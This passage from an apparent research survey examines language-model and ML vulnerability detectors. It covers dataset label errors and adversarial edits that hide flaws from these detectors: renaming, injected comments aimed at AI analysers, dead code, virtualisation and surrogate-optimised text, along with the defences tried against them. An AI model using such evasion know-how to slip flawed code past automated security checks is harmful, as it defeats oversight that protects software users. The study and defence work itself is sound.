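All these experiments assume that the labels are right. For *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. The figures for BigVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul come from an earlier check by DiverseVul's developers. The last column gives the share of vulnerable test functions that also appear in the training set.

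| Dataset | Method of labelling | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Copies in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | By hand | 94% | not reported |
| Devign | Partly by hand | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | Automatic | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEFixes | Automatic | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | Automatic | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | Automatic, with stricter rules | 86% or 92% | 0% |

With a sample of 50, the share of these Devign labels that are correct could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, and most would be wrong even at 37%.

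The errors arise mainly because, when a commit fixes a vulnerability, the datasets label every function it changed as vulnerable. If a commit adds the bounds check to `read_name` and also tidies the spacing in a neighbouring function, the old versions of both functions are labelled vulnerable. For Devign, people first judged which commits were security fixes, but many of the commits they selected fixed no vulnerability. BigVul contains identical functions with opposite labels.

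PrimeVul, the dataset that Ding and colleagues built in response, labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if an expert's description of the vulnerability identifies it. These two rules account for the 86% and the 92%. The dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Older code is in the training set and newer code is in the test set, so a model can't learn from a later fix.

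StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. The PrimeVul score is lower than the 5.7% F1 that would result from labelling every function vulnerable, which would give a recall of 100% but a precision of only 3%, because only about 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable.

Vulnerable functions are somewhat more common in BigVul, at about 5%, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but this explains little of the fall. A detector that catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would have an F1 of about 68% on BigVul and 62% on PrimeVul. The rest of the fall must come from other differences, such as the labels, the copied functions and the newer code. The two F1 scores don't show how much each contributed.

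Ding and colleagues object to F1 because a tool for real projects must above all avoid false alarms. They propose adjusting a detector until it wrongly flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measuring the share of vulnerable functions it misses. Even then, the detector would raise up to 50 false alarms for every 10,000 safe functions.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Showing a detector the same function before and after a fix tests more directly whether it recognises the flaw. Risse and Böhme did this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024) and found that leading detectors could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Ding and colleagues also tested pairs and required both answers to be right, so a detector that gives both versions the same label never succeeds. Even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing,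 which succeeds a quarter of the time.

Risse and Böhme took their pairs from the Devign data. By the stricter standard of Ding and colleagues, only 36% of the functions labeled vulnerable in these pairs are actually vulnerable. In many pairs, then, the "patch" removes no flaw from the function, and a detector that gives both versions the same label may be right. The poor results on PrimeVul's pairs are stronger evidence because their labels are much more accurate.

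Risse and Böhme also trained detectors on edited code. This helped against the edits used in training, but the benefit mostly disappeared when they tested with different edits. Code2seq and the contrastively trained encoders showed the same pattern.

A detector should give the same answer when `len` is renamed to `size`, but a different one when a fix changes `>` to `>=`. Training it to ignore small edits in general makes it more robust, but may also make it less able to distinguish the vulnerable and fixed versions in a pair.

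*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2025) found that in almost all the cases it examined, whether a function was vulnerable depended on code outside it, so even a perfect reader couldn't decide from the function alone. For example, `read_name` is safe if every caller first checks that `len` is between 0 and 31, but vulnerable if one caller passes on a length taken straight from the network. The paper also found that a classifier can score highly on the popular datasets using only word counts, which don't show whether a check comes before a copy. A high score can therefore come from words that happen to correlate with the label.

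### Reading attack success rates for these detectors

When some labels are wrong, an attack's success rate can count corrected answers as successes. Suppose a detector flags 100 functions labeled "vulnerable", of which only 24 really are, as in the sample from the Devign data. An attack changes 54 of the answers to "safe". If it works equally well on the vulnerable and the mislabeled functions, it hides about 13 real flaws and corrects about 41 false alarms, but the reported success rate is 54%.

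Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) warn in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* that a mislabelled function can also make a detector look robust. If the detector flags harmless code for a reason the edits don't affect, each unchanged answer counts as resistance. Label errors can thus push the rate up or down, and we can't correct for them without checking the functions.

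Low clean accuracy also means that many of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, and the attack success rate on guesses doesn't measure how well a detector recognizes vulnerabilities. A detector that always answers "vulnerable" has an attack success rate of 0%, because no edit can change its output. If a detector instead picks either answer with equal probability for each new version of a program, an attacker with ten tries would succeed 99.9% of the time, since $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$.

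CodeBERT's accuracy of 64% on the Devign data is only ten points better than always answering "safe". As a rough model, suppose it recognises 22 of every 100 functions and guesses the other 78, getting 54% of those right. That makes 22 + 42 = 64 correct answers, two thirds of which are lucky guesses. ALERT changes 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct answers, and under this model all of those could be lucky guesses. It changes 77% of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers, which is too many for lucky guesses to account for all of them.

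The attacks show that an attacker can often get flagged code past these detectors, which is a practical problem whatever the reason for the flag. They don't show that the edits made the detectors miss a flaw they had detected. To test that, one could take verified pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, keep those where the detector flags only the vulnerable function, and attack that function. Few pairs might remain, because models do badly on them.

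## Detecting vulnerabilities with large language models

The detectors in the previous section consist of an encoder and a classifier, which researchers train on labelled functions. A general-purpose large language model doesn't need this training. The user gives it code and an instruction, such as "Label this code vulnerable or safe", and the model outputs a text answer, often with an explanation or a suggested fix.

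### How a written verdict depends on a vector

A language model has no separate classifier, but the code still passes through learned embeddings. The model looks up a vector for every token of the instruction and the code, updates these vectors in many layers, and uses the last one, $h$, to predict the next word. Every word $w$ in its vocabulary has an output vector $o_w$, and a softmax over the dot products $h \cdot o_w$ gives the probabilities $p(w)$, as in code2vec. If the answer is a single word, either "safe" or "vulnerable", the verdict depends on the difference between two logarithms, in which the softmax's denominator cancels:

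$$\log p(\text{safe}) - \log p(\text{vulnerable}) = h \cdot (o_{\text{safe}} - o_{\text{vulnerable}}).$$

The model is more likely to answer "safe" than the alternative when this number is positive. The two output vectors therefore act as a classifier, and an edit hides a flaw if it moves $h$ to the "safe" side of the boundary. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the verdict, and each step becomes part of the input for the next, so an edit can also affect the verdict by causing a mistake in an early step.

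A model's input includes the instruction as well as the code, and rewording the instruction can change the verdict on the same code. The model also reads comments in the code as ordinary text, and current models can't reliably distinguish text to analyse from instructions to follow. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that attackers have already put text aimed at AI analysers into real malicious files.

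### Single readings and agents

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun and colleagues write that these detectors are often used as automatic checkpoints that block or pass each proposed code change without a human reviewer.

Companies also scan whole codebases. SC Media's *AI security's cost bottleneck isn't tokens* reports on tests by Contrast Security, a security vendor. A scan of 1.8 million lines with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them would cost about $128,000 in engineers' time. Three scans of the same 50,000 lines agreed on only about 17% of the findings. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the download tool curl, described a scan of its 176,000 lines with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low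 severity.

A model can judge a piece of code after a single reading, or it can work as an agent and investigate further. To check the function `read_name` from the previous section, an agent could open other files to see whether every caller limits `len`, then compile the program, send it a 40-byte name and watch for a memory error. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes such a system, which divides a codebase into parts, challenges its own findings and then tests them on running code.

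A crash is strong evidence of a flaw regardless of variable names, but the absence of a crash is much weaker evidence of safety because the agent may have tried the wrong inputs. An attacker who hides a flaw wants the agent to judge the program safe, which the agent can't confirm by running it. The agent also has to suspect a function before testing it, so an edit that makes the function look harmless on first reading may prevent the test.

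Access to the surrounding system can change many verdicts about vulnerabilities. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes tests in which an agent that examined the environment re-graded 75% of 9,967 high-severity cloud findings. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource. Source code has a similar problem, because the safety of a function often depends on its callers.

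### Six language models and a fine-tuned encoder

For the survey *SoK*, Wu and colleagues compared six large language models with UniXcoder on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe C and C++ functions from BigVul. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B an instruction without examples. UniXcoder had been fine-tuned for ten rounds on BigVul's training set.

On unedited code, UniXcoder reached an F1 of about 0.85, and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Wu and colleagues then tried six attacks, including renaming and adding code that only looks like a safety check. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy for UniXcoder and five of the language models under the four attacks they ran on both languages.

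| Model | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −29.1% | −31.5% |

The experiment by Wu and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that robustness has little to do with clean accuracy. The six language models differed too little in clean accuracy to show whether robustness depends on it, and the one model that was clearly more accurate was also among the most robust. Still, the language models differed widely in robustness, so clean accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing among them.

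UniXcoder also had an advantage because its training and test functions both came from BigVul, so it could learn that dataset's labelling patterns, including the errors described in the previous section. Its lead might be much smaller on code from other projects. GPT-4o's gain on C++ is mostly a result of its low accuracy before one of the attacks. One of the six attacks pushed some models towards "vulnerable" and others towards "safe".

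In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used a dataset called MegaVul to test which properties of code affect detection. In C, the six language models caught 91% of the flaws in resource management but only 79% of those involving pointers. The position of the flaw within the function made no difference. The models did better on longer functions, perhaps because these give them more context. However, longer functions aren't much harder to attack. Sun and colleagues found only weak correlations between a function's length and the success of their attacks, from −0.17 to −0.02.

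### Edits that help the detector

Obfuscation makes code hard to understand without changing what it does. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models with between 7 and 671 billion parameters on 565 files, each containing a known flaw. Every file had 12 edited versions. Some changed the layout, for instance by renaming variables or deleting comments. Others changed how the program stores its data or the order in which its code runs.

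A detection counted only if the model named the right type of flaw. The table gives the share of all tests in which an edit made a model stop detecting a flaw, and the share in which an edit made it detect a flaw it had missed. The last column is the first share divided by the average share of flaws detected before the edits, which approximates the attack success rate.

| Files | Found before edits | Lost | Gained | Lost, as a share of those found |
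|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 Solidity contracts | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| 84 C++ files | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| 143 C files | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| 210 Python files | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

Li and colleagues describe Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, as the most sensitive to obfuscation, and C and C++ as more stable. They divide the number of lost detections by all tests, including the many in which the model had found no flaw before obfuscation. Dividing by only the flaws found before obfuscation reverses the order. The models lost more than half of their detections in C and fewer than a fifth in Solidity.

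The gains in detection nearly match the losses. Deleting the comments, for example, raised DeepSeek-V3's detection rate on the C files from 17% to 22% and DeepSeek-R1's from 29% to 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that some edits remove misleading cues, so the model focuses more on the flaw. That may be part of the explanation, but some changes in both directions could be random. Testing the unedited files twice would show how many verdicts change without any edit.

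The most damaging edit was virtualisation, which translates a program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them. On the C files, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's detection rate from 29% to 5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 17% to 1%. For C and C++, Li and colleagues report a success rate of about 80% for virtualisation and about 75% for the next most successful edit, mixing in a second programming language. Human reviewers would be unlikely to miss either edit, so both are a greater threat where nobody reads the code.

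GPT-4o made all the edits. When Dipongkor and colleagues had GPT-4 edit contest programs, it often broke them, so some of the measured losses may come from files in which the edit removed the flaw or broke the program, especially for a change as drastic as virtualisation.

Under a looser scoring rule that counts any report of a flaw, even one of the wrong type, most models did better on the edited files than on the originals. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters went from 39% to 80% on the C files after renaming. Li and colleagues conclude that models can still detect that a flaw exists but have trouble identifying its type. However, every file contained a flaw, so a model that reports flaws more often whenever code looks strange would also score higher. Only a test with edited safe files could distinguish the two explanations.

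### Reasoning models and coding agents

In the Qwen and Llama families, models trained to reason step by step lost more detections than the ordinary versions. Li and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reasoning and stability. But a model that finds more flaws in the original files can also lose more detections, and counting losses over all files doesn't correct for this. Wu and colleagues' results don't show the same pattern. GPT-4o, their most robust language model, and Llama 4 Scout, one of the least robust, both answer without a reasoning stage.

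Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex. They used 40 files on which the edits had most changed the 15 models' results, worsening them on half the files and improving them on the other half. On the Solidity, C and C++ files, the agents found more flaws than the models, both before and after the edits. On the Python files, some of the models did better than the agents.

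The paper is unclear about how much less the edits affected the agents than the other models. It calls the agents substantially more robust in one place, but in another says that the edits affected them almost as much. The choice of files also favours the agents, because the other models had done unusually badly on half of them after the edits. Almost any new system would look better on those files.

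The researchers then replaced the model inside Copilot with DeepSeek-V3. On the Python files, this version of Copilot performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the model rather than the agent software around it. A single file often cannot run without the rest of its project, so the agents probably had little opportunity to use their main advantage, which is running code.

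### Complete resistance

Sun and colleagues tested six detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 of them from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. They tried to hide the flaws with five attacks. One renames an identifier, one adds a comment, two add text that has no effect on the compiled program, and one adds dead code.

Each attack inserts text that the attacker finds by searching on a surrogate, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. As in DAMP, the search uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. It raises the average of $\log p(\text{safe}) - \log p(\text{vulnerable})$ over ten vulnerable functions, so the attacker can reuse the text on thousands of other functions and on other models.

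An attacker needs only one of the five attacks to work. Sun and colleagues therefore measure complete resistance, the share of detected flaws that survive every attack tried. If $D$ is the set of flaws detected before any edit, and $R_k$ contains those that the model still detects under attack $k$, then

$$\text{CR} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2 \cap R_3 \cap R_4 \cap R_5|}{|D|}.$$

The success rates of the individual attacks don't determine this number. Suppose a detector catches 100 flaws and each of five attacks hides 40 of them:

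| Attack | Hidden flaws if the attacks overlap fully | Hidden flaws if they spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | 1–40 |
| 2 | 1–40 | 41–80 |
| 3 | 1–40 | 81–100 and 1–20 |
| 4 | 1–40 | 21–60 |
| 5 | 1–40 | 61–100 |
| Survive all five | 60 | 0 |

Complete resistance can therefore be anything from 0% to 60%, although every attack has a success rate of 40%. If success with one attack had no bearing on success with another, it would be $0.6^5$, or about 8%. In general, for attacks with success rates $a_1$ to $a_5$,

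$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_k a_k\Big) \;\le\; \text{CR} \;\le\; 1 - \max_k a_k.$$

These are the results for the six detectors. "Transferred" means the attack used the text optimised on the surrogate. For three models, the researchers also optimised the text on the detector itself.

| Detector | Flaws detected before edits | Complete resistance, transferred | Complete resistance, optimised on the detector |
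|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | – |
| StarCoder2 (15 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| CodeAstra (7 billion) | 69.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 22.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 31.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

CodeAstra, a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, detected 3,454 of the 5,000 flaws. When Sun and colleagues optimised the text on CodeAstra itself, the model still detected only four of those flaws under all five attacks.

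GPT-5-mini did far better than the rest, with a complete resistance (the share of detected flaws that no attack hid) of 56%. Each attack hid between 11% and 28% of the flaws it had detected, so its complete resistance could have been anywhere from 4% to 72%, and would have been about 34% if the attacks had worked independently. The higher measured figure means that the attacks tended to hide the same flaws, presumably those that the model had detected with the least confidence.

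### What GPT-5-mini's 56% is worth

GPT-5-mini also flags 54% of safe functions. This could explain some of its lead, since no edit can evade a detector that flags every function. But it can't explain the whole lead, because CodeAstra flags 70% of safe functions and has almost no resistance.

GPT-5-mini detected 73.6% of the vulnerabilities before the attacks and still detects 56% of those afterward, or about 41% of the total. It flags unmodified safe functions at a higher rate than vulnerable functions edited by an attacker, so using it to screen code would block many safe functions and miss more than half of the edited vulnerable ones.

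Sun and colleagues also applied the attacks to 500 safe functions. No model changed its verdict on a function it had classified as safe, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacks specifically hide flaws. But this result was to be expected, because the attacks push every verdict towards "safe". A more informative measure would be how often the attacks turned false alarms into correct answers. If they did so as often as they hid real flaws, the inserted text would be making any code look harmless.

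Transferred attacks also give only an upper limit on a detector's robustness. Against the larger Qwen model, renaming succeeded 26.9% of the time with text optimised on the surrogate and 92.6% with text optimised on the target itself. Nobody outside OpenAI can optimise text directly on GPT-5-mini, so Sun and colleagues tried text optimised on the larger Qwen model instead, but the success of renaming rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. In code search, a small surrogate was enough to mislead nearly every other model, perhaps because the query gave them all the same words to match, whereas a detector has no query.

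Optimising an attack on the target model doesn't always help. It raised the success rate of renaming against CodeAstra from 4.7% to 85.4%, but lowered that of another attack from 42.6% to 16.6%, probably because the search got stuck. Without optimisation, random renaming succeeded 7% to 30% of the time, depending on the model. Random text in a comment succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for optimised text.

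All the edited functions should keep their flaws, but about 9% of the renamed functions that Sun and colleagues could test no longer compiled, and they counted these as failed attacks. The optimised names often look unnatural, so a style checker might flag them.

### Cleaning, voting and retraining

The simplest defence is to delete comments and preprocessor lines, which are instructions to the compiler, before giving the code to the model. This stops three of the five attacks completely but has no effect on renaming or dead code. It also changes the model's results on ordinary code. Llama 3.1 detected 1,552 flaws before the deletion and 1,685 after it, so text that never runs had evidently affected its results.

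A second defence makes five copies of the function, randomly renames up to two identifiers in each and takes a majority vote. It lowered the success rate of renaming attacks by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Replacing every local name with a standard one, as VulDeePecker did, would be more thorough but could reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, meaningless names lowered GPT-4o's detection rate on the C files from 16% to 7%.

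For the third defence, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on adversarial examples of all five kinds and then optimised new attacks against the retrained model. Several defences in earlier sections lacked this test.

| Llama 3.1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected without an attack | 31.0% | 24.7% |
| Attack success, comments | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Attack success, dead code | 86.7% | 68.2% |
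| Attack success, renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Complete resistance | 0.1% | 3.9% |

Training nearly eliminated one attack and made another twice as effective. After it, the model detected about 1% of all flaws under every attack.

Another option is to have a language model rewrite suspicious code into a more normal form first. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task, translating small obfuscated programs into Python. For six of the seven models, the extra step lowered accuracy or didn't change it. With GPT-4.1, for example, it fixed 70% of the failures caused by obfuscation but caused errors in 8% of the successes, and there were many more successes than failures.

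The stronger models hardly needed the help. GPT-4.1 translated 93% of the original programs correctly and 90% of the obfuscated ones. A model can therefore often work out what edited code does, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it can still misjudge whether the code is safe. The two tasks aren't equally hard, however, because the translated programs were short, self-contained functions from a well-known benchmark, which the models may have seen during training. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) directly examine whether language models understand edited code, and Sun and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such models remain unreliable at detecting vulnerabilities in realistic settings.

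### Safe code that looks vulnerable

Attack studies mostly count missed flaws, so a detector that raises too many alarms can still score well. AWS's *The state of AI for security* (2026) introduces the Deception Benchmark, which exposes this problem. About half of its samples are vulnerable. The others contain a pattern that often indicates a flaw, along with a measure that makes the pattern harmless. For instance, a program may put a user's input into a database query but prevent the input from running as a command.

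The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. In 6,988 of these, a vulnerable and a safe version differ by a small fix. In the other 2,707, the code stays the same and the protection lies in its surroundings, such as a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS tested 12 models with two instructions, one that directly asks for a verdict and one that also asks for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Each cell gives the share of safe samples flagged and the share of flaws missed, in that order:

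| Model | Direct question | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% / 1.5% | 10.1% / 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% / 0.9% | 58.6% / 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% / 0.2% | 32.5% / 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% / 5.2% | 24.9% / 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% / 2.2% | 31.8% / 19.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 84.2% / 1.1% | 10.2% / 44.2% |

No model kept both false alarms and missed flaws below 10%, which AWS considers necessary for practical use. When asked directly, most models flagged nearly everything. When asked for proof, they flagged less but missed many more flaws. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate under either instruction, with 77% and 79%. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4.

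These error rates don't apply to ordinary code. They are high partly because AWS tested draft samples on leading models and discarded those that the models classified easily. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) used a different benchmark and found that general-purpose models flagged between 15% and 46% of safe functions. The paper argues for specialised models, and one such model had the lowest rate, at 9.7%. Where only 3% of functions are vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, even a 15% false-positive rate means nearly five false alarms for every vulnerable function.

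AWS wrote all of its samples for the benchmark, so the models can't have seen them in training. *OpenAnt* warns that public benchmarks are probably in the training data of current models, and the same could be true of the datasets in the three attack studies.

An instruction that asks for proof moves borderline verdicts towards "safe", so an attacker should need a smaller change to the code to hide a flaw. Rewording the instruction to reduce false alarms may therefore make a detector easier to evade, but AWS didn't test any attacks.

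The newest models in the three attack studies are GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5-mini, all released in 2025. The best indication of how later models would fare comes from code search, where Wang and colleagues found that misleading names still lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pairs in the Deception Benchmark would suit the test proposed at the end of the previous section, which attacks only flaws that a model can tell from their fixes. AWS would have to run such a test itself or share the labels, which it keeps secret to prevent cheating.
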